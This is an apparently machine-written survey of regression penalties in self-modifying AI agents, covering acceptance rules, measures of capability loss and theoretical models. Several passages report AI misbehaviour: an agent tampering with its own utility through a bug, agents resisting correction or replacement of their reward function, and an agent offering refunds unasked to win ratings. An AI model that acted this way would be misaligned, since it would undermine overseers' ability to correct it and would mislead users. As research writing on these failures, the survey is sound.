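# Regression penalties in self-modifying AI systems: keeping old capabilities while the system rewrites itself

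## Self-modifying systems and how they lose capabilities

A self-modifying AI system changes its own prompts, code, tools, memory or weights, and the changes it accepts affect its later work, including its later changes to itself. Most current examples are agents that run on a large language model, which reads a task, calls tools such as a command line or a search engine, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer. Such a system can improve without an engineer rewriting it, but it can also get worse at tasks it already handled, because an edit that fixes one failure may break something else. A regression penalty is a rule that counts those losses against a proposed change. It requires comparing the new version with an earlier one task by task, and any task the new version can no longer do lowers its score or blocks its adoption.

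Researchers often call the strong form of this process recursive self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reserves that term for systems in which a kept change alters how the next improvement is made. This includes an agent that rewrites itself and then takes part in the next cycle, but not a program that searches for better solutions under fixed rules. The distinction matters for lost capabilities because an agent damaged by its own rewrite must then find and repair the damage itself.

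### One round of self-modification

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in general terms. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) gives a minimal working example.

The round begins with the current version, the one in use when someone or something proposes a change. In Xu's experiments, this is a language model with fixed weights plus a short program, initially 49 lines of Python, that passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model generates and returns their output. The current version attempts 60 tasks from five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which range from software engineering to bank customer service. An outer program saves a full record of every attempt, successful or not, with scores and the graders' comments.

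Next, in the proposal step, the same model, running on the same program, receives the records and an instruction to improve the program, and it edits the code. This produces a candidate, the version that would result if the change went through. In other systems a separate, stronger model writes the edit, but the rest of the cycle looks much the same.

Last, an acceptance rule decides whether the candidate replaces the current version. These rules vary widely. Xu's requires little more than that the edit stay within a limit on new lines and that the new code can finish one task with a mock model, and it never compares the two versions' scores. In the process that Cai and colleagues study, candidates must first perform well on a validation set, a group of tasks kept for judging changes. The rule in *HarnessEvolve* (2026) accepts a change only if accuracy rises on the current batch of tasks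 and does not fall on a number of earlier batches. A candidate that passes becomes the current version and the starting point for the next round; otherwise, the system keeps the version it had.

In one of Xu's runs, a bad edit got through and each later round built on the previous round's mistake, which the acceptance rule could not prevent. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of two OpenAI models in the study, added code that shortens the conversation history when it grows too long. The code guaranteed that only the system prompt and the task description would be kept, so it could delete the user's requests, which arrive later in the conversation in tasks that involve a user. Task runs grew longer because the model kept looking for information it no longer had. Luna, as editor, blamed useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over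 the next three rounds. After five rounds, its average score was 37.24, compared with 46.47 for the 49-line program it had started from.

### What can change, and what each change can break

A language model's harness is the prompts, code, tools and memory around it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed and are not part of the harness. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides its harness into four editable parts: the system prompt, hooks that intervene at set points in a run, a memory of lessons, and the tools. Stored skills and memories are part of the harness, but they deserve separate treatment because they fail differently from the other parts.

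**Harness instructions and code.** A system that edits its own harness typically loses capabilities by applying a sensible precaution too widely. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, let a system rewrite its workflow (the sequence of steps and prompts it follows) while it practised on difficult customer-service tasks. It kept adding validation steps. Each was reasonable on its own, since a malformed intermediate result can ruin a long task. Together, they made the workflow reject valid but slightly unusual actions, fall back on conservative behaviour, and end episodes it could still have saved. Performance on simple tasks suffered because of checks that only hard tasks needed. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, use the term over-triggering for the general pattern in which a broad rule written for recent failures also applies to tasks that already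 worked.

In a sharper case from Xu, a harness written by GPT-5.6 Sol went through five rounds on the original benchmarks and then two more on a new one, Claw-Eval. Over those two rounds, its Claw-Eval score rose by 2.54 points, but its score on GAIA2, one of the five original benchmarks, fell from 47 to 38. Xu traced the drop to a rule from the last edit that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete. Xu had mixed 20 previously solved tasks into each new batch to prevent such losses, but the sample that the model read before that edit happened to include no tasks from the affected category.

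**Stored skills and memory.** In this literature, a skill is a reusable written procedure that the agent looks up when a task seems to call for it. Skill libraries have limited room. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent worked through algebra, then geometry, then number theory, writing new skills as it went. Once the library was full, the system evicted the skills it used least often. The agent had no need for geometry skills during the number theory stage, so it used them less and they became candidates for eviction. Ranking skills by recent use works only while the mix of tasks stays the same. A memory store can lose useful entries the same way, or keep them but stop retrieving them because newer entries compete with them.

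**Weights.** A neural network stores its abilities in weights shared across many tasks, not in separate entries, so training on a new task can overwrite what an old one relied on. Yu and colleagues had small models train themselves on medical questions, one specialty after another. Each model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. Accuracy on anatomy, the first specialty, fell as training moved on to biochemistry and dentistry. Their mathematical analysis gives a reason why keeping updates small isn't enough to prevent this. When the weights are at a local optimum for the old tasks, the harm from a small update depends on how sensitive those tasks are to changes in its direction, so one update may do no harm while another of the same size does a good deal.

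Most of the scores Yu and colleagues report compare ordinary self-modification with a version that protects old abilities, both measured at the end. After the workflow experiment with GPT-5.1, the protected system solved 52.8% of the simple tasks and the unprotected one 41.8%. This 11-point gap measures how much protection helped, rather than how much the unprotected system had lost since the start. For skills and weights the gaps are much smaller, between 0.1 and 2.6 points, so the paper's account of the mechanisms is more persuasive than the size of most of the effects.

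### Regressions, trades and chance differences

A regression is a task or behaviour that an earlier version managed and the candidate version does not. A task that neither version can do is a gap in ability, not a regression. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as a win if only the candidate solves it, a regression if only the current version solves it, and a tie otherwise.

People sometimes excuse regressions as trades, and some of them are. A team may decide that a coding agent can get somewhat worse at poetry if it gets much better at debugging. Cai and colleagues allow this kind of trade. Under their rule for adopting a change, the gain on tasks the current version fails must exceed the largest loss the rule tolerates on tasks that version used to solve. This is a trade because someone set the terms beforehand. The loss on each task is still a regression, but the designer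 has counted and accepted it.

An experiment by Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, looks like a trade in the final table and was nothing of the kind. They gave the model Qwen3.8-27B control over both its harness and its training, and told it to become better at using knowledge. The system first rewrote its harness; the rewritten system then composed 48 training examples and trained a new set of weights on them. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy rose from 82% to 85% and then 88%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. The instructions had included the sentence "Preserve the agent's other capabilities." But the acceptance rule checked only that each new version was valid and would run, and so the instruction had nothing behind it. (The GPQA figure belongs to the final system, which leaves open whether the new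 harness or the new weights did the damage.)

Scores can also change by chance. Language models usually produce their output with some randomness, so the same version can pass a test once and fail it the next time. In a different run by Qu and colleagues, accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a gain of one problem out of 30. A drop of the same size would be equally weak evidence of a regression, whereas the fall on GPQA Diamond in the knowledge run was about 24 questions. Yang and colleagues compared evolved harnesses with a minimal starting harness across eight programming languages and three models, and found almost no gain for Python, or for GPT-5-mini in any language. These differences were within the spread between repeated runs, and the team recorded them as null results, not as regressions.

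Some candidates also score higher by luck, so *PACE* (2026) criticises acceptance rules that keep any candidate whose noisy score rises. Strictly, a regression is a fall in the probability of success, and a single pair of attempts gives only a rough sign of it. If the current version solves a task nine times in ten and the candidate five times in ten, one attempt by each may well show no difference, even though the candidate is less reliable.

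### An example in numbers

Suppose that a system has 100 tests, each of which a version either passes or fails. The current version passes 60 and the candidate passes 63. Running both on the same tests gives four possible outcomes:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current version passes** | 48 | 12 |
| **Current version fails** | 15 | 25 |

The candidate gains 15 tests and loses 12, which Wang and colleagues write as wins w = 15 and losses ℓ = 12. The other 73 tests are ties. The average score rises by 3 points, but the candidate fails 12 of the 60 tests that the current version could pass, a regression rate (ρ) of 12/60, or 20%.

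An acceptance rule based only on the average adopts this candidate. A regression penalty counts the 12 losses separately, by subtracting something for each loss, limiting how many are allowed, or both. The designer has to decide how many gains offset one loss, and a statistical test can help judge whether 15 gains against 12 losses could be due to chance.

### The names of the idea

"Regression penalty" is not a standard term. Zhang and colleagues define it as the total drop in score across tasks whose scores fell by more than a set noise threshold, divided by the number of all tasks. Much of the relevant work uses other terms, so a search for one term will miss work that uses the others.

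The idea came to machine learning from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after every change to see whether anything has stopped working. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) applied it to image classifiers and used the term "negative flip" for an item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the measure to language tasks, using the terms "regression-free model update" and "backward compatibility". *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes update regression, which concerns the same task before and after an update, from catastrophic forgetting, a term from research on sequential training for the loss of earlier knowledge when a model learns from new data. Self-modifying systems can suffer from both. Yu and colleagues use the term "capability erosion", and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists "self-evolving harnesses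 without regression" among the field's open problems, particularly for tasks that are rare but important.

Papers may calculate metrics with the same name differently. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides the number of negative flips by the total number of test items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of items that the old model got right, as Wang and colleagues do for ρ. The candidate above has a "negative flip rate" of 12% under the older definition and 20% under the newer one.

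## Why a better average score does not protect old capabilities

A self-modifying system arguably needs no regression penalty if it judges every proposed change by a complete utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome and so covers all the work anyone wants from the system. Losing a capability then lowers that number by the capability's value. If the change still raises the number overall, its gains outweigh the loss, and a separate penalty would count the same loss twice.

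The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2007, takes this idea furthest. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an agent that may rewrite any part of its source code at any time, but only after proving that the rewrite benefits its future expected utility. A rewrite that breaks an old skill can pass only if the proof accounts for the loss of that skill. Current language-model agents have no safeguard nearly this strong. They test a proposed edit on some tasks, if they test it at all, and nobody can prove how a rewritten agent will perform on future tasks.

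### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt and colleagues dropped the proof requirement and asked what an agent would do if it chose its actions well. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy (the complete rule for choosing actions) that it will follow at the next step. If it chooses the same policy again, it does not modify itself. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies utility k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is also between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less.

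Whether an agent's freedom to rewrite itself does harm depends on how it values the future. If it scores the future with its future utility function, its best option is to install one that assigns maximum utility to everything. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1, and has no further reason to win. Another agent might score the future with its current utility function but assume that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It then expects rewrites to change nothing, so it is indifferent between them and may damage itself by accident.

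The safe design, which the paper calls a realistic agent, judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a rewritten version of itself would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy such an agent moves to will choose actions exactly as good as the original policy's, as measured by the original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. If the agent has acted optimally so far, it won't choose a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so choosing that successor has a strictly lower expected utility than keeping the original. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

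The theorem assumes that the initial policy is optimal, that the agent knows how each rewrite will affect its later behaviour, and that its utility function and its beliefs about the environment do not depend on the rewrites. Even under these demanding conditions, the guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own actions lead to, and a later policy may act badly in others.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a utility function need not punish self-modification. They see an advantage in leaving the punishment out, since it would also deter harmless improvements such as a faster program with the same behaviour. A regression penalty is narrower and would not apply to the faster program, which loses no capabilities. Still, where the theorem's conditions hold, their reasoning implies that a regression penalty is unnecessary too.

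However, the theorem preserves value according to the original utility function, so it protects a capability only as far as that function rewards it. If the designers left a skill out of that function, the agent may discard the skill and, as Everitt and colleagues point out, will also resist the designers' later attempts to correct the function.

### How small errors grow

No real agent is perfectly rational, so it matters whether an almost perfectly rational agent is almost as safe. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the 2016 model, in which the agent can rewrite itself without limit, but allows four kinds of imperfection, each with an upper limit on its size.

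Three of them concern what the agent knows. It may have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or a discount factor that is too low. Such an agent still picks the action it judges best, and its maximum loss does not grow with time. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10 units of utility from any point onwards. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 of those 10 units, however often it rewrites itself.

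The remaining imperfection is that the agent doesn't always choose the best action, and here the damage can grow exponentially. Let ε be the most utility that the agent's choices can cost it, as valued at the start. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t the expected loss from that step onwards, compared with putting the original policy back, can reach

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent values it from step 1. The agent stays within its limit if this discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term in the formula caps δ at the most the agent could lose.

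With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent starts within 1% of the best possible result. The limit on its loss then rises as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step onwards, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

A simple agent comes close to this limit. It has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and at every step it switches to the next policy in a fixed series. The first 44 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action, so the agent gets no reward from step 45 onward. Valued from step 1, this reduces the total by 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the limit. Anyone who ran the 45th policy against the first on this one task would see the loss immediately, because the first policy still takes the good action.

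Rare situations raise a similar problem. If an agent fails completely after an observation that has a 1% chance of occurring, it loses 9 units when the observation occurs, but its expected loss is only 0.09 units. Tětek and colleagues use a case like this to show that their limit applies only to the average loss, and that the loss in a particular history can be far larger.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues say that such agents need not all do this badly, and their model leaves out any human who might correct the agent. How much the result matters also depends on the reason for discounting. If people really do care that much less about later steps, they have lost only ε. The result is worrying when designers want good performance throughout and introduced discounting only because planning far ahead was too hard to compute. Even so, one cannot simply infer from the 2016 theorem that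 an agent close to optimal can safely judge its own rewrites.

### What the score leaves out

The figure of 0.2 depended on a utility function that was never wrong by more than 0.01 per step. A benchmark score is a much worse stand-in for what people want. If no test covers a skill, the score is the same whether or not the system has it, so the error on tasks that need that skill can be very large. At an error of 0.5 per step, the formula gives a possible loss of 10 out of 10, which is no guarantee. Designers of current systems have this problem whenever they use a handful of benchmarks to decide which changes to keep.

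Suppose people use a system equally for five kinds of work, but its score covers only four of them. A change adds 3 points on each of those four and takes 20 points off the fifth. The score rises by 3 points, while average performance across all five falls by 1.6 points. The system in the *RSI-Env* experiment lost its science knowledge in a similar way.

Adding the missing tests to the average only partly solves the problem, because gains elsewhere can still offset a loss. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had coding agents train three small language models and measured the results in five domains. The selected models gained an average of 2.3 points over their starting versions with Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.6 with OpenAI's Codex, but lost 0.3 with a third agent, CheetahClaw. Across the agents, scores tended to improve by 4.3 points in medicine and 3.2 in code, but training made the models worse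 at mathematics. An acceptance rule based only on the 2.3-point average gain would have adopted the new models despite the loss in mathematics.

Some of the gains were also less meaningful than they seemed. Ministral-3-3B had the largest relative improvement, from 23.65 to 38.46 in medicine, but the starting model often failed to end its answer with an option letter, so part of what it learned was how to format an answer. In an average, a 10-point gain from better formatting fully offsets a 10-point loss in mathematics.

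Other studies of agents that train models report much more consistent success. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that agents improved on the starting model on all seven benchmarks. In one run, Claude Code raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor and found them strongest on narrow tasks with clear scores, and well behind on broader training.

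These results are good evidence that agents can raise a score they are given. They are weak evidence about regressions, partly because the agents started from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. A base model that solves only a tenth of the problems in a test can't lose much on that test. A system that already does useful work every day has many more capabilities to lose, and a higher score on the benchmark it was trained for doesn't show whether it kept the others.

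### A score that rises and then collapses

Even the score that drives the changes can fall. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained two sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights, on competitive programming problems using REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, an automatic grader marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The measure of success was pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt.

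In one continuous run of 200 training steps, which Lin used to show the shape of the curve, the larger model's score rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by the end. The main experiments chained ten training campaigns of 20 steps each, with each campaign starting from the model the last one had produced. Lin repeated most chains with five random seeds. Scores often fell in these campaigns too, but by less. In an average campaign, the larger model peaked at 34.3% and finished at 16.6%.

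The type of problem and the objective stayed the same throughout the long run, so the collapse did not come from new tasks overwriting old ones. Lin attributes it to continued training narrowing the model to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards, at the expense of the wider range of solutions it could write at the start. The early improvement was real, but it did not predict the collapse. The model also could not easily recover. When Lin restarted training from the step-50 model, it reached 81% after 20 more steps, but a restart from the step-150 model finished at 0%.

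The size of the drop below the models' original level is less certain. After five campaigns without controls, the larger model scored 12.3% on a set of Python problems it had not trained on, down from 25.0% before training. Models with the same training scored 41.5% on a different set of Python problems, but Lin gives no score for the untrained model on that set.

Lin tried several remedies. CARE, short for Capability-Aware Research Experience, acts between campaigns. It keeps a memory of how each training strategy affected each capability, then decides whether to reuse the strategy, adapt it, try it briefly or reject it. Its design is close to a regression penalty: choose the strategy with the largest expected gain on the target, provided that the risk of a serious loss on any protected capability stays below a set limit. Early stopping works inside the cycle of campaigns in a simpler way: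 it carries forward the best model from each campaign and ends the next one about three steps after the point where the last one peaked. Lin also replaced REINFORCE with GRPO, a method that rewards each solution according to how it compares with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The final scores after ten campaigns were:

| | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no controls | 4.9% | 11.8% |
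| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO, no controls | 6.8% | 20.7% |

CARE helped the smaller model in four of five seeds but did little or nothing for the larger one. A large part of the problem was that CARE's gate examined each campaign only after it had ended. For the larger model without controls, about 78% of the fall from peak to final score came in a single training step on average, usually around step 17 of 20. Choosing a better model to carry forward wasn't enough either. The CARE runs reached an average best score of 47.9% during their ten campaigns but finished at 13.8%, which Lin attributes to small errors that compounded from one campaign to the next.

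The results provide less evidence about CARE's central idea, protecting many capabilities at once, because the gate in the main experiments used only the ratio of the final score to the peak score on the training task. A small trial that added C++ accuracy finished at 15.1% over three seeds, too close to 13.8% to show a difference. Lin also compared the final CARE and uncontrolled models from four seeds in Python and C++. For one seed, the model that was better at Python was worse at C++, so a gate that used only the Python score would have selected the wrong model for anyone who cared about C++.

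### The cost to useful change

A separate penalty may also reject changes that would have helped, and Lin's experiments give some direct evidence of this. In a shorter test with three campaigns of 50 steps, the larger model finished at 22.5% without controls and at 15.7% with CARE's memory and gate alone. The gate had too few past results to work from and intervened too often. Adding the final part of CARE, which adjusts the gate's threshold when its predictions turn out wrong, brought the score back to 22.0%. A badly calibrated gate is plausibly worse than none, though the ranges across seeds overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

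A system can also make more progress by changing itself less. Early stopping shortened campaigns, and the larger model finished with a higher score, although only three seeds support that figure. In the ten-campaign runs, CARE averaged 141 training steps, compared with 165 for the uncontrolled runs, and its final score was no lower. When many of a system's changes to itself are harmful, it loses little progress by rejecting some of them.

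A rule against regressions can be too strict. Suppose a designer rejects every candidate that fails even one test the current version passed. If the current version solves each of 60 tests 19 times out of 20, an exact copy has only about a 5% chance of passing all 60 in one attempt, so the rule would reject nearly every candidate. It would also reject rewrites that break something the system could have repaired in the next round. This is a particular problem for large redesigns, which seldom work perfectly the first time.

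A penalty need not be so strict. The candidate in the previous section's example gained 15 tests and lost 12. If a loss counts as much as a gain, the candidate is better and the penalty changes nothing. The candidate is worse only if a loss counts more than 1.25 times as much as a gain. The objection that penalties slow progress is therefore mostly an objection to weighting losses too heavily, and a designer who can justify weighting losses and gains equally doesn't need a penalty.

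### When a plain average is enough

Losing some old capabilities in exchange for a better average score is defensible under fairly specific conditions. The tests must cover everything the system will have to do, in the same proportions as real use, and any new success must make up for the loss of an old one. A team entering a programming contest scored only by the number of problems solved might meet these conditions if it tests on a good sample of contest problems. It has no reason to care which problems its system solves, so a version that solves 15 new problems and fails 12 it used to solve is better.

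Suppose a bank's customers have learned which requests its customer service agent can handle, and staff have stopped checking those. If a new version handles 15 more kinds of request but fails at 12 of the old ones, the failures affect requests that people rely on it to handle, while the new abilities may go unused for months. The average score counts each gain and loss equally, so it would rise even if the losses hurt the bank more than the gains helped it.

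Some departures from these conditions have simpler remedies than a penalty. If the tests cover every kind of task but in the wrong proportions, the designer can correct the weights in the average. If some losses matter more because the tasks are more valuable, the designer can give those tasks more weight. But these weights can't express a preference for keeping what already works, because they count a gain on a task exactly as much as a loss on it.

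Missing tests are harder to deal with. A penalty based on the same tests as the average won't detect the losses that the average misses, however large the penalty is. To protect skills that the driving score leaves out, the designer has to test them separately, choosing tasks that the system can already do and whose loss would matter to someone.

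## Deciding which capabilities to protect

The protected set is the collection of tasks and behaviours on which an acceptance rule counts losses. It can't be complete, because people can ask a language-model agent for almost anything, while a designer can run perhaps a few thousand tests per candidate. It should also leave out things the system can do that have become useless or were never worth doing. The designer has to decide what counts as one item, where the items come from, how much each one matters, and which losses to accept.

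### What counts as one item

The simplest capability to protect is a single task that a version passes or fails, such as repairing one bug or settling one customer request. A loss is easy to record, and an engineer can open the failed attempt to see what went wrong. But people seldom care about a single test. A bank that relies on an agent for refunds cares whether it can process them in general, and one failed test may reflect only an odd detail of that test.

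Designers can instead group tasks into skills and count a loss when the score for a skill falls. This can change whether a candidate counts as having regressed. The candidate in the earlier example gained 15 of 100 tests and lost 12. Suppose the tests cover ten skills, with ten tests each. If every skill loses one or two tests and gains at least as many, no skill has got worse. With the same totals, ten of the 12 losses could fall in one skill, and the system would have gone from passing all ten of that skill's tests to passing none.

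A group's average score can also hide the loss of one task, just as an average over all tasks can. An agent that learns to refund hotel bookings and forgets how to refund train tickets may keep the same refund score. A reasonable rule is to group two tasks only if someone who lost one would accept the other instead.

Some of the things worth protecting are behaviours that appear across many tasks, such as asking before deleting files, refusing to write malware, or telling a user that a plan is bad. An agent can lose any of these and still complete every task it is tested on. Detecting the loss requires examining the record of the run as well as its result. The reviewer can be a person, another model, or a program that counts particular actions, such as a coding agent reading a file before editing it.

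### Where the tests come from

Of the capabilities a system could protect, its past successes take the least effort to collect. The system saves each task it solves and reruns it later, as in PowerPlay, a design for a system that invents its own problems and keeps a growing list of the ones it has solved. Because the system has passed every task on the list at least once, a later failure may be a regression. However, the list covers only the tasks the system has encountered, and it includes lucky successes and any wrong answers that a faulty grader accepted.

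Real user requests are a better guide to what people depend on. A designer who samples them at random gets common requests in roughly the right proportions, but will often miss rare ones. If a kind of request makes up a share p of all traffic, a random sample of n requests will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a kind that makes up 1% of traffic. For a kind that makes up 0.1%, the designer needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

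Rare failures can still affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. A failure that affects one in 100,000 of those users reaches 5,000 people every week, but a sample of 3,000 conversations would probably contain no example of it.

Someone therefore has to write the tests for rare and severe cases by hand, starting from what could go badly wrong, regardless of how often it comes up. They can look for these cases in reports of past incidents and in any written statement of how the system should behave. Any rule in that statement without a matching test is a gap the designer can find before a candidate does any damage.

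A test built from a sampled request also needs the conversation history, stored memories and tool results that came before the request. A test that starts from a blank session will still pass if a change breaks only sessions that have run for hours.

### Weighting losses by severity

Once the tests exist, the simplest way to compare two versions is to count every test equally. This can give the wrong answer when a few failures do most of the harm. Suppose that the candidate with 15 gains and 12 losses is a bank's customer service agent, and the designer gives each kind of request a severity weight, measured in units of one minor request:

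| Kind of request | Tests gained | Tests lost | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a charge on a statement | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Changing an address | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Freezing a stolen card | 0 | 2 | 10 |

With equal weights, the candidate has a net gain of 15 − 12 = 3 tests, so the bank adopts it. With severity weights, the gains still total 15, but the losses total 4 + 6 + (2 × 10) = 30. The net score is now −15, so the bank rejects it.

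If a stolen card has weight s relative to a wrong address, the balance is 15 − 10 − 2s, which is negative for any s above 2.5. The designer therefore only has to decide whether a stolen card is more than 2.5 times as serious as a wrong address, which is often easier to agree on than an exact figure such as ten.

Severity weights are separate from the penalty weight λ, which sets how much more a loss counts than a gain and is 1 in this example. The severity weight on each test should also correct for how the designer chose the tests. For example, if the designer added stolen-card tests because the traffic sample had too few, the number of these tests no longer reflects how often customers make that request.

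In a weighted sum, enough small gains can offset any loss, however severe. Under the weights above, a candidate that lost the same 12 tests but gained 31 minor ones would pass. If no number of small gains could make up for failing a test, the designer can take that test out of the sum and reject any candidate that fails it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users, could block a release, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress over time. The list of blocking tests has to be short and the tests reliable, or chance failures will block almost every candidate.

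### Losses worth allowing

The designer should retire tests for skills that have become obsolete. Suppose a coding agent has learned to work with an online service that has since shut down, and one of its tests runs against a saved copy of that service. The agent will pass the test as long as it keeps the useless code, and a candidate that deletes the code will be scored as having lost a capability.

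Other successes don't reflect real ability. A test might check a function on only three inputs, and the current version might pass by returning stored answers for those inputs. A candidate that tries to implement the function properly but makes a small mistake will then fail a test that its predecessor passed. In such cases, developers should repair the test and rerun both versions on it. Both will probably fail, so the task counts as a gap in ability rather than a regression.

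It is harder to spot successes that the grader recorded correctly but that nobody should want. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service agent that learns from its memory that refunds tend to earn good feedback, and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. If the grade is the customer's rating, each of those conversations goes onto the list of past successes. A regression penalty would then make the habit harder to remove, because every candidate that stopped offering unrequested refunds would seem to have lost a capability.

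Developers should decide which losses to allow before anyone sees the candidate's results, because attractive gains make it tempting to explain away losses. Keeping a written record of each retired test and the reason for retiring it makes that harder to do. The system being modified should not be able to retire its own tests, since deleting a test hides a loss as effectively as falsifying its result.

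### Abilities that no current task needs

If a system deletes a tool that none of its current tasks use, every test score stays the same, and the loss appears only when a new task needs the tool. Holtman (2020) designed a penalty for this kind of loss in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*.

The agent in that paper maximises a reward function that people can replace through an input terminal. The agent might try to prevent the replacement, so Holtman adds a safety layer that suppresses most of its incentive to do so. The layer works by making the agent plan as if its current reward function will never change. As a side effect, the agent has no reason to maintain equipment that only a future goal would require.

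Holtman demonstrates the problem in a simulated car factory. At each step the agent can build ten petrol or ten electric cars. Its first reward function, R_P, gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the agent's sixth action, people upload a new function, R_E, which gives 1 point for an electric car and subtracts 2 for a petrol car. The machinery for electric cars will break beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops production at step 3 to maintain it. With R_P alone, the agent skips the maintenance, builds petrol cars until the switch, builds electric cars for three steps, and then can do nothing useful for the rest of the run.

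The remedy is to add a penalty to the first reward function:

R_PM(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) − 10,000 if V_E(x) < 5, and R_P(x, x′) otherwise.

Here x is the state of the world before a step and x′ is the state after it. V_E(x) is the total discounted reward an agent could expect from state x onwards if it pursued R_E optimally. It measures what the factory could do if its goal were electric cars, even while its goal is petrol cars. Ten electric cars are worth 10 points, so a value below 5 means the factory's whole future output of electric cars is worth less than half of one normal step. The penalty equals the reward from 500 steps of petrol production, whereas the maintenance takes one step. With the penalty in place, the agent stops at step 3, does the maintenance, and builds electric cars until the end of the run.

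To protect more than one ability, Holtman sums over a set F of possible reward functions:

R_PF(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) + Σ C_i(V_i(x)), summed over every R_i in F.

Each V_i is the value the agent could reach if its goal were R_i, and each C_i is a function that turns that value into a penalty.

With this approach, the designer must choose which goals to cover instead of which tasks. In Holtman's example, a penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars doesn't keep the factory able to switch to paperclips unless someone has included paperclips in F. Holtman cites related work that builds similar penalties from random reward functions, intended to prevent irreversible damage to an agent's surroundings. Random goals don't depend on what a designer thinks to include, but most of them would be goals that nobody has.

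The formula also differs from a regression penalty in using a fixed floor, so an ability can shrink to a small fraction of its former level before any penalty applies. To penalize regressions, a designer would replace the floor with the value that the earlier version could reach.

The simulated agent has an exact model of its world and can calculate every V_i, but nobody can calculate these values for a language-model agent. A rough substitute is to reserve some kinds of task that no user currently requests, such as work in an uncommon programming language, and run both versions on them with the same time and tools. This will underestimate what a system could do with practice, since an agent may fail a new kind of task at first and do it well after a day of feedback.

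### The ability to keep learning

A change can also leave every present ability intact but make the system worse at acquiring new ones. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this using statistical learning theory in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. They treat the system as a learner that uses m training examples to pick one predictor from a family of predictors. Self-modification can change the family.

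The important property of a family is its capacity, which is measured by its VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines can divide three suitably placed points on a plane into any two groups, but they can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A family with a larger capacity can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it needs more examples before a good fit to old data is strong evidence of a good fit to new data.

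This creates the tension in the paper's title. Adding predictors to a family never worsens the best available fit to the existing examples and often improves it, so a system that judges changes by fit will tend to approve larger and larger families. If the family grows without limit, the system can eventually fit any data it has, so a good fit is no longer evidence of anything.

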